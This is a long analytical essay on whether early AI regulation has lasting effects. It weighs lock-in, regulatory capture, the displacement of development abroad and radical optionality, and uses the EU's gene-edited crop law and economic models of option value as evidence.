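Barnett and colleagues work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, explains that the dispute matters for policy because governments have little power to steer technology if every path leads to the same inventions. Nuclear weapons also support the essay's argument less than Barnett and colleagues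 suggest, since only nine countries have them and many others could have built them.

Even if policy has little effect on which technologies arrive, it may still affect who controls them. Somebody would have invented the telephone without Bell, but Bell received the patent. The company built on that patent became AT&T, which dominated American telephony until the government broke it up in 1984.

Early advantages do not always last. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, but neither dominates world markets today. They argue that trade redistributes resources and that high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. However, they also credit governments with breaking up companies that become too powerful, as the US government did with Standard Oil. Standard Oil therefore lost its lead partly because of a law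 that had stayed in force.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that regulation can cause delay. A five-year delay could change which country leads, or how much safety research people finish before AGI arrives. They themselves assume that timing matters when they argue for faster automation, because they expect automation to bring cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today.

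Finally, if compute determines the path to transformative AI, governments can regulate compute. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, which is difficult to hide, whereas anyone with a computer could copy encryption software in the 1990s. The claim that compute determines the path therefore gives much more reason to doubt the lasting effect of rules on deployment than that of rules on chips and data centres.

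### The period between AGI and superintelligence

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a narrower argument in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, an essay from March 2025. He thinks policy can influence superintelligence a great deal, because states could decide whether anyone may build it, who may do so, and on what conditions. But he expects the decisive choices to come after AGI is in wide use and before superintelligence exists. He thinks this period will probably last years, because businesses will be slow to adopt AGI, data centres take time to build, and further progress may need new technical breakthroughs.

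He thinks detailed policy for superintelligence written before then will mostly fail, because politicians will not consider measures on the necessary scale until AGI has visibly disrupted the economy. He also thinks no one yet knows enough about how the technology will develop beyond AGI, which risks it will bring, or what governments will be able to do by then.

This may also be a terrible time to make decisions. Leicht describes three dangers. If AGI replaces many white-collar workers, angry voters may demand crackdowns on the technology or social programmes that governments cannot sustain. Countries without access to AGI may fall behind, and some may attack a rival before it becomes too strong. Officials may also be unable to keep up with events. He therefore wants people to work now on the labour market, wider access to advanced AI and the competence of governments. He is sceptical about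 specific early rules but thinks the condition of institutions at the start of the period will matter.

His argument depends on such a period existing, and he says it does not apply if AI improves itself very rapidly. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems able to build their own successors might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though it did not consider this inevitable. If that period lasted six months, most legislatures could do little in it that they had not already prepared. According to an article in Lawfare, leaders who do nothing now may later have to act in a hurry, without the infrastructure or mutual trust they need. Leicht has since argued for the Obernolte–Trahan bill, saying that it would begin to build federal infrastructure and that waiting for a better bill would lose time.

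### Hanson's doubts about lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could make an arrangement permanent, even with AGI. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had argued that AGI might let a group preserve its values forever because software need not die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it changes and tends to stop working well as everything around it changes.

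Immortality would not let one group impose its values on everyone else either, since many immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thinks a takeover would require a single AI to improve so fast that it overpowered the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in might cause one itself.

Goldstein and Salib raise a similar doubt about *AGI and Lock-in*, the source of MacAskill's main example. Its argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and none has ever existed. They do not see why the many groups in a democracy would agree to create one, when elections and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent that.

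MacAskill answers some of this in a later Forethought essay, where he points out that a stored copy of an AGI could be used to check later versions for drift. He also describes a route that needs no dominant power. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, several powers could each keep what they held indefinitely. But defensive advantages have so far been temporary, and a stable balance between powers would not by itself stop each of them from changing its own laws.

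### How long a rule must last

People who want early rules can reply that a rule only needs to last until the transition, not for centuries. This reply works best against the objection that governments may repeal the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 10% chance each year of repealing or gutting a rule. A rule that took effect in 2027 would then have a 59% chance of lasting until 2032, but only a 9% chance of lasting until 2050. At any constant rate of repeal, the objection is much weaker if AGI is near.

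This reply does not resolve the problem of avoidance, which can happen within a few years. Even a rule that binds today's leading developers may soon fail to cover others. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, observes that the most dangerous models currently belong to some of the most safety-conscious organisations, and he expects less careful developers and people acting in bad faith to catch up. Obsolescence also remains a problem and may get worse. If AGI arrives in 2032, legislators have less time to repeal a rule, but the technology must also change more each year.

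Hanson's objection also stands, but it concerns the later question of whether the arrangement that emerges from the transition would last. Someone who cares mainly about the transition and the decades after it can ignore the objection.

Preventing extinction is an exception, because its effect lasts without any lock-in. If a testing rule prevented an accident in 2028 that would have killed everyone, the benefit would remain even if the government repealed the rule in 2029. MacAskill argues that sceptics cannot easily make the same exception for an AI takeover. If AI disempowered humanity, an AI civilisation would probably carry on, and calling that outcome worse in the long run requires judging an AI civilisation against a human one. A sceptic who is willing to make that judgement needs another reason for refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

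### Whether the future will be as changeable as the past

MacAskill's roulette wheel is a good answer to sceptics who expect present arrangements to end because earlier ones did. But on his account the wheel slows only once advanced AI exists, and until then governments can go on repealing laws as they always have. His reply therefore weakens the argument from repeal only for arrangements that people make or preserve after the transition.

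Rival countries could keep avoiding rules until one power dominated the others or they bound themselves by a treaty that AGI enforced. Even then, new technologies could keep making old rules obsolete until little was left to invent, and MacAskill expects AGI to cause a burst of invention lasting years or decades. Of the three, obsolescence is therefore the hardest for supporters of early rules to answer.

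The roulette wheel analogy also partly supports the sceptics, because nobody can predict from the throw where the ball will land. In his essay, MacAskill counts an effect only if it is predictable, but the analogy gives no reason to think that the effects of AI rules are predictable.

### What would count against the sceptics

The sceptical view would be hard to defend if a rule changed how frontier developers trained or tested their models and they kept the change after the rule was repealed, even though it cost them money. It would also be hard to defend if export controls held a rival several years behind despite smuggling, or if officials used a law from the mid-2020s to restrain systems its drafters had not foreseen. Leicht's version would look weaker if governments got through the first crisis over AGI mainly with detailed plans written years earlier.

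Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump signed one of his own that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Perhaps the staff and methods left over from the earlier policy made this possible, in which case that policy still had an effect after its repeal. Or perhaps the new models were alarming enough that any president would have done much the same. If governments that had never tested AI models set up equally good programmes just as quickly, the earlier American policy probably made little difference.

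## The case that early regulation makes the long run worse

People who fear early regulation treat path dependence as a reason to wait, because a mistake in an early rule could last until AGI arrives.

Some opponents of early regulation worry about AGI itself and think bad rules would make a catastrophe more likely. Others mainly want economic growth, and would object to an expensive rule even if it had no effect on AGI. The two groups often oppose the same bills, but they would disagree about a costly rule that made a catastrophe less likely.

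### Rules that aim at the wrong target

Officials who enforce a rule need something they can measure, such as training compute. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how such a measure can fail to match the rule's purpose, and calls this "governance misspecification". AI researchers have the same difficulty when they train a system to maximise a score that only roughly matches what they want.

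*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay for LawAI, argues that governments have a terrible record of predicting where technology will go. One of its examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. The Act made manufacturers of digital recorders pay a royalty and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either. But an obsolete rule like this does little harm, so the example is better evidence that the effects of early rules fade than that early rules make things worse.

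A badly aimed rule would make AGI more dangerous only if it used up effort that could have reduced the danger. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum essay online by July 2023, illustrates this with a short story, which it does not offer as a prediction. A safety researcher suspects that a new model has unexplored dangerous abilities. But the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator will not approve it until someone fixes this, so her manager tells her to work on nothing else. The essay compares such rules to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects.

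Another forum post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicts that companies will present a new and more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one, to avoid the cost of certifying it again. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as a version of an older aircraft. Two of them crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Aviation is also evidence against the general argument, since governments regulate it heavily and flying is extremely safe. However, engineers largely agree on what makes an aeroplane safe, while AI researchers disagree about what would make an advanced system safe. The argument is therefore stronger against rules that prescribe particular safety methods than against rules that require companies to report their test results.

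*Law Proofing the Future (2026)* argues more generally that new technology rarely needs new laws written in a hurry, because general legal principles already apply to it. Negligence law, for example, can make a company pay for harm that its carelessness causes, whatever technology it used. But lawsuits would be no use after an accident that killed everyone.

### Dean Ball's approach

In *How I Approach AI Policy* (Hyperdimensional, 2025), Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains when he would support new rules. He distinguishes the language models of that time from future systems that could act on their own over long periods and keep learning from experience. He guesses that developers will first build such systems between 2029 and 2035, but he does not think this guess is reliable enough to justify a costly rule that could affect millions of people. He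 argues that regulation is path-dependent and commits everyone to assumptions that particular people made at a particular time.

This is why he opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He suspected that models would soon create biological and cybersecurity risks, but was not confident enough about when or how. He said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their reasoning, catch mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and he decided that it could do this. A year later he supported SB 53, which became California's frontier AI law.

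Ball also objected that SB 1047 would have written compute thresholds into statute, and that these were out of date even before the veto. This objection is weaker because SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027, and SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. His growing confidence that the threat was real better explains his change of position.

Ball still favours "no regrets" policies, which would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives. He expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist. A reader of the essay pointed out that, if he is right, wise rules may be harder to pass by the time legislators know what they are.

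### Costs that favour large companies

Complying with a rule usually involves some fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, for example, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that earned $50 million, but 0.01% for one that earned $50 billion.

People who want growth worry that differing state rules will prevent new companies from competing. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Representative Kat Cammack's view that companies could not survive under a different framework in each of 50 states. The Trump administration wants federal rules to override state ones. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an op-ed supporting the White House's proposed framework, warns that a "tangled thicket" of conflicting state rules will develop if Congress does not act. Londono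 (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considers conflicting state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating.

This case for a single federal law is hard to reconcile with the argument that early rules address the wrong problems. If early rules are probably mistaken, it may be safer to let several states try different rules than to adopt a federal law that no state can correct.

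People who worry about AGI fear that regulation will strengthen the companies advancing capabilities fastest. In another story from the forum essay, a law forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence. Useful open-source models become illegal, so everyone must buy from a few large companies, whose profits double. In a third story, researchers who want to study how AI systems work internally cannot get permission to use enough compute. Military contractors get permission easily because they have long-standing government ties and officials wrote the rules with them in mind.

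Current laws can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California does from its heaviest duties. The argument is stronger against licensing, because a company that cannot get a licence cannot operate. But if licensing leaves fewer developers, they might find it easier to agree to slow down, though the essay's characters are sarcastic about this idea.

In the discussion of the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that supporters of regulation had hardly considered how regulatory capture might increase the risk of extinction. Capture happens when companies gain influence over their regulators. Another participant had argued that regulation often misfires but that doom is even more likely without it. Ngo replied that people who think disaster is likely should be especially careful not to make things worse in case they are mistaken. His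 argument is a good reason to avoid drastic measures, but it applies equally to people racing to build AGI.

### Development that moves elsewhere

Strict rules in one country might move AI development to another instead of stopping it. In the forum essay's hypothetical scenario, a popular film about human extinction frightens the United States into shutting down its AI laboratories. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues in China and elsewhere. One to four years later, the technology has reached the same point, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did on weak systems in the meantime proves almost useless.

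The author does not think this exact story is particularly likely. Winter and Bullock make the same argument more cautiously. They think it is unclear whether restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long term, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research.

How much AI development moves abroad depends on the rule. A company can avoid a US restriction on training models by training them in another country, if it can find enough chips and electricity there. A rule about sales is harder to escape because the company would lose customers by leaving the market, as with the Brussels effect.

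A slow American regulator could give developers a reason to leave, even though other countries may have strict rules too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and that a security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. But he adds that most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

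### The power of a licensing state

A government with the power to license AI could refuse licences for bad reasons. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) claims that the department could then nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous, and that this would discourage people from building better AI. The bill is milder than this suggests, because it asks the department to propose options for oversight, with nationalisation as one possibility.

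In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also written for Cato, Londono (2026) argues that the prospect of a presidential veto gives Congress a reason to pass light-touch rules. He thinks these could deal with the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation.

People who want growth worry that officials will arbitrarily block useful products. If AGI can make political arrangements almost permanent, as MacAskill argues, a government that decides who may build it could also use that power to stay in office.

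The computer fraud law under which a court convicted Robert Tappan Morris shows how officials can stretch a broad power. The law made it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Congress was mainly worried about hackers, but in 2008 prosecutors persuaded a jury to convict a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, on the theory that she had broken the law by violating MySpace's terms of service. A judge overturned the conviction in 2009, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, 35 years after Congress passed it. Courts can correct an overbroad law, but perhaps not before AGI arrives.

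### A lost lead

Regulation might also end a country's lead in AI. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. He told the laboratories they could slow down voluntarily, although an agreement between them to do so might violate antitrust law.

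People who worry about AGI may want one developer to have a lead because it gives that developer time to be careful. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its rivals when it builds a system that might be dangerous. It could spend almost six months testing the system and still release it first. If regulation had already shortened its lead by four months, it would have only about two months for tests.

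This helps only if the developer is willing to stop. The developer has lost little if a rule made it spend those four months on safety research that it would otherwise have needed to do later, but if it spent them on useless paperwork, it has less time for safety.

### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

European law on genetically modified crops is a good test of these arguments because legislators regulated the technology early and have only recently made a major correction. The EU adopted its first directive in 1990 and replaced it in 2001. The 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and official authorisation before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment. It defines GMOs largely by how they are made, and it exempts plants whose breeders used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because people had long grown such plants without apparent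 harm.

In 2012 scientists described how to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Breeders can use it to make small changes that radiation might also cause, usually with fewer unwanted mutations. But in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption from the EU's GMO rules covered only older methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore had to go through the full GMO process, even if they contained the same mutation as an exempt plant. This is governance misspecification, because the directive was meant to ensure safety but used the breeding method as a proxy for it.

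The European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's GMO rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes it as the most radical change to those rules in three decades. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the new rules depend on a plant's final genetic make-up, not on how a breeder produced it. Officials will treat a plant like a conventional one once they have verified that it qualifies. Plants with more complex changes will remain under the GMO rules. *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) explains that the reform will not apply until 17 July 2028 because the Commission first has to write detailed rules.

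The correction will take effect ten years after the court's ruling and sixteen years after scientists described the method. If a mistake in an AI law took that long to correct and AGI arrived in the early 2030s, the correction would come too late.

There is also some evidence that development moved abroad. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance of the technology in much of Europe. *The Brussels Times*' "New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels" (2026) lists gene-edited crops that are already available or in advanced development outside the EU, including low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize. European farmers also feed their animals imported genetically modified soya. Europeans might similarly use foreign AI models that nobody had been willing to develop in Europe.

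The evidence that regulation favours incumbents is less clear. An expensive approval process favours large seed companies, but the reform might too. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) reports campaign groups' fear that patents on gene-edited plants will entrench these companies. Legislators added safeguards, such as farmers' right to save and replant seeds.

The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. Many Europeans did not want to eat genetically modified food, and supermarkets had begun removing it from their shelves before 2001. Strict law may therefore have partly resulted from public opposition, and farmers might have planted few of these crops even under looser rules. Delay also has different consequences for the two technologies. European farmers can plant gene-edited crops in 2028 that they could not plant in 2018, so they have mainly lost the benefit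 of the years between. With AGI, a country might never recover from falling behind or from deploying a dangerous system.

Genetically modified crops have not caused a catastrophe, so their history mostly shows the downsides of caution. Nuclear technology is a more balanced comparison. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing air polluted by other energy sources. But they also point out that almost nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons.

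### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers the most direct reply to people who want to deregulate AI for the sake of national advantage. He calls their policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- Durable lead: a period of faster development gives a country an advantage that its rivals cannot quickly remove.
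- Low drag: removing regulation speeds up development enough to matter. (The name describes the policy's aim, and the assumption is that existing rules are a serious drag.)
- Net strategic benefit: getting there first makes the country safer overall, despite the risks of rapid and lightly regulated deployment.

This reply counters the arguments about displacement and a lost lead. It does little to weaken the arguments about wrong targets and state power, because those would apply even if only one country could build AI.

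Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last is Stanford's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. At that rate, the gap would have closed by about May 2025, but in 2026 DeepSeek v4 Pro still trailed the Western frontier by an estimated three to six months. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a short lead can persist because the leader keeps improving while others copy its earlier work. A lead of a few months could also become much more valuable if AI systems start to speed up the development of their successors.

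Whether regulation seriously slows AI developers depends on the regulation. Abiri notes that the median time to approve a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. Britain's AI Safety Institute aimed to test models in 30 days. A frontier developer with a lead of three to six months could probably keep it if it had to wait 30 days before releasing a model. If it had to wait ten months, about the median for drugs in 2012, it could lose its lead in released products, though it could go on developing its next model in the meantime.

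Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He notes that European investment in AI grew by 80% in 2024 despite the EU's AI Act, but the Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025. He also cites a British "sandbox" in which financial technology companies test products with help from a regulator. Its participants raised 15% more funding, but that is weak evidence of how much compulsory safety rules burden companies.

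The assumption of a net strategic benefit is the most important, because a durable lead is not worth having if it makes the country less safe. Abiri argues that cheap AI already helps propagandists and hackers, that more capable models could help many more people make biological weapons, and that a race to AGI encourages developers to cut safety tests short. Deregulation would remove some defences against these dangers, and a rival that stole a model's weights would gain the same capabilities.

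Abiri's argument is strongest for accidents. If an American company lost control of an AGI, Americans would suffer even if China were years behind. The argument is weaker for misuse by foreigners, because American rules would not stop a hostile government from using its own models. Abiri also argues mainly against removing safety rules to win a race, whereas Ball wants to wait for evidence of a threat before adding costly new ones. Ball's support for SB 53 is compatible with much of Abiri's argument.

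For people who worry about AGI, the benefit of a lead depends on whether the leader would use it to slow down when its systems became dangerous. A company can promise to do this, but without a rule or an enforceable agreement it can break that promise when a rival starts to catch up.

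## The case for building government capacity and keeping rules revisable

To hold a leading developer to a promise to slow down, a government would need to know how capable the developer's models were, have staff who could tell an alarming test result from an ordinary one, and have legal powers it could use quickly. Some people want governments to acquire all of this now, but to wait until they know more before making most decisions about what AI companies may do.

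### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call this approach "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term, while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
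- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

A preview of the essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, but its conclusion still seems to depend on something similar. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money and effort on preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of helping would justify its cost a thousand times over. The same reasoning would justify a very expensive restriction on AI companies, unless the restriction might also forfeit enormous benefits. They think it might, because they prefer the rule of thumb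 that new technologies usually help society in the long run. Someone who expects transformative AI to go badly could therefore accept all four published assumptions and still want strict rules now.

They think an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so its supporters should back preparation in the meantime.

People with very different aims could support this approach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over the development of AGI in a hurried national project. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to prevent such centralisation by developing defensive technologies first. Winter and Bullock argue that a well-prepared government would run Aschenbrenner's project better and be less likely to need it. Dean Ball wants private bodies to do much of the regulating, but his plan needs a competent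 public office to license them. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, favours policies that would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

### The proposed measures

Most of the measures would give governments better information. Winter and Bullock want developers to publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind. It would have required companies building the most advanced systems to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security about their internal safety tests and how they protected their model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits.

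They also want to protect employees who warn the government about a danger. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Other employees are mostly protected only if they report a breach of the law, and a dangerous model may not break any law. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken the law. American railway workers already have similar protection.

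Another proposal is to let an agency update the definitions that decide which models a law covers. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a cost threshold can become outdated. The bill would have let an agency change its compute threshold, but changing the $100 million would have required new legislation. Legislators probably added the fixed amount to reassure small companies, so an updatable definition would have given those companies less certainty.

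Governments need skilled staff to test AI models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates these models, a basis in law and more funding. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding. They also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

Finally, they want better protection for model weights, because a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. They propose detailed but voluntary security standards, which the government could encourage by making them a condition of federal contracts.

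For the same reason, they oppose preempting state laws before Congress has decided what should replace those laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so if the moratorium had passed, Congress would probably have been slow to reverse it or replace it with a federal law.

### Option value

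In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value was uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that a planner who uses the average of the possible values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner does not mind risk.

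Suppose a road would bring benefits of 60 if built now, or 54 if built a year later. The forest in its way is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and researchers will find out which within the year. The forest's average value is 50, so building now gives an expected net gain of 10. If the planner waits, there is a 50% chance that the forest will turn out to be worthless and the road will bring 54, and a 50% chance that the planner will keep the forest and gain nothing. Waiting therefore gives an expected gain of 27, even though the delay makes the road less valuable.

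If the planner waited a year and learned nothing, the expected gain would be only 4. The other 23 is quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the delay lets people learn something. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it can fail if people are very unwilling to give up consumption now for more later.

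Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can support either light or strict regulation of AI. A law may be hard to repeal, which is a reason to wait before passing it, but releasing a dangerous system may also be hard to reverse, which is a reason to restrict it until people know more. Which reason is stronger depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how easily people could correct it.

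### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the second kind of waiting mathematically. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how advanced the technology is by then.

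Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Let Q_O and Q_N be the output a sector would get from the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. Let ρ be the rate at which society discounts the future, η the probability that a sector cannot switch back, and δ the damage per unit of the new technology's output. In a simple version of the model, a sector should switch when

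Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector currently gains by switching. On the right, μλη is the current rate at which a disaster would strike and trap the sector. The bracket is the total loss if that happened, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

The best policy is to adopt a technology slowly at first and faster as fear of a disaster fades. If the damage would be large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its future damage would be greater and a short delay matters little compared with its enormous long-run benefits.

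Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They assume that half the sectors using the new technology would be trapped. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. In the 2.6% case, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, by which time the probability of disaster has fallen to roughly 9%.

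Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also start in the wrong sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. The government could correct this with a tax that was higher in more dangerous sectors. Or it could ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let companies in other sectors adopt it freely.

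Acemoglu and Lensman's approach is close to the opposite of radical optionality. They would restrict the riskiest uses first and relax the restrictions if no disaster occurred, whereas Winter and Bullock would start with light rules and tighten them if evidence of danger appeared. Both pairs want to preserve options. They differ because in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, widespread use is the step that may be irreversible, while Winter and Bullock also worry about rules that are hard to change.

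The model has several limits that matter for AI:

- People learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If they learned more by using it, early experiments would be more valuable.
- The new technology must grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. An AI that made the economy grow by 10% a year would be outside the model.
- A disaster reduces output but does not kill everyone. The economist Charles Jones has shown that attitudes to risk and the exact form of the damage can greatly change the answer.
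- The choice is about using a technology, not inventing it. A developer could lose control of a model that it had never released.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the model's parameters are hugely uncertain and that faster adoption might be better if rules could prevent misuse. Their figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, not recommendations. Their main contribution is to show that waiting can be worthwhile even when a technology's expected benefits are large.

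### A worked example

Invented numbers can show when capacity is a better choice than strict rules. Suppose AI is dangerous with probability p = 0.1, and a dangerous AI causes a loss of L = 1,000. Strict rules cost C = 40 and avert the loss with probability s = 0.5. Building capacity costs only k = 2. It lets the government impose the same rules in time with probability q, and the government does so only if AI is dangerous. The expected costs are:

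- doing nothing: pL = 100;
- strict rules now: C + p(1 − s)L = 90;
- capacity: k + p[q(C + (1 − s)L) + (1 − q)L] = 102 − 46q.

If the chance that the government acts in time (q) is 80%, building capacity has an expected loss of 65.2, far lower than that of strict rules. If q is only 30%, the expected loss is 88.2, barely lower than that of strict rules. Capacity beats doing nothing if q is above about 0.04 and beats strict rules if q is above about 0.26. People who agreed on every other number could therefore disagree about policy because they disagreed about whether a warning would come in time.

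The required chance also depends on how likely AI is to be dangerous:

| Probability that AI is dangerous | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of strict rules now | Chance of acting in time above which capacity beats strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 26% |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 67% |
| 50% | 500 | 290 | 92% |

Building government capacity instead of imposing strict rules now saves money if AI turns out to be safe. The more likely AI is to be dangerous, the smaller the expected savings and the larger the expected loss from acting late. This is one reason people who think AGI will probably cause a catastrophe often find radical optionality too weak.

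Even 26% may be hard to reach. A clear warning must appear early enough, the responsible office must still exist, its staff must recognise the warning, and politicians must then act. If each independently had a 70% chance, the chance of all four would be about 24%, and strict rules would be slightly better.

Some of Winter and Bullock's own examples suggest that information and staff are not enough. They note that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. The agency had experts and excellent data. Its failure supports Winter and Bullock's view that institutions respond badly to exponential growth, but it is also a reason to doubt that a well-staffed AI office would recognise a warning in time.

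The example also leaves out false alarms, in which the government imposes strict rules on safe AI. If these happened with probability f, the expected loss from building capacity would rise by 36f. At q = 0.8, that loss would still be lower than under strict rules unless f was above about 0.69. At q = 0.3, it would be higher if f was above just 0.05.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This can make a strict rule less risky, because the rule can expire if it proves unnecessary. The three-year limit on preemption in the June 2026 House draft would similarly return power to the states.

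Suppose that, in the worked example, the government imposes strict rules now and learns whether AI is dangerous after incurring a fifth of their cost. It keeps the rules if AI is dangerous and always lets them expire if AI is safe. The expected cost falls from 90 to 61.2, which is less than the 65.2 for capacity with an 80% chance of acting in time. If the government fails to remove unnecessary rules half the time, the expected cost is 75.6. A strict rule with a sunset clause is therefore a good choice only if the government can be relied on to let it expire when it is no longer needed.

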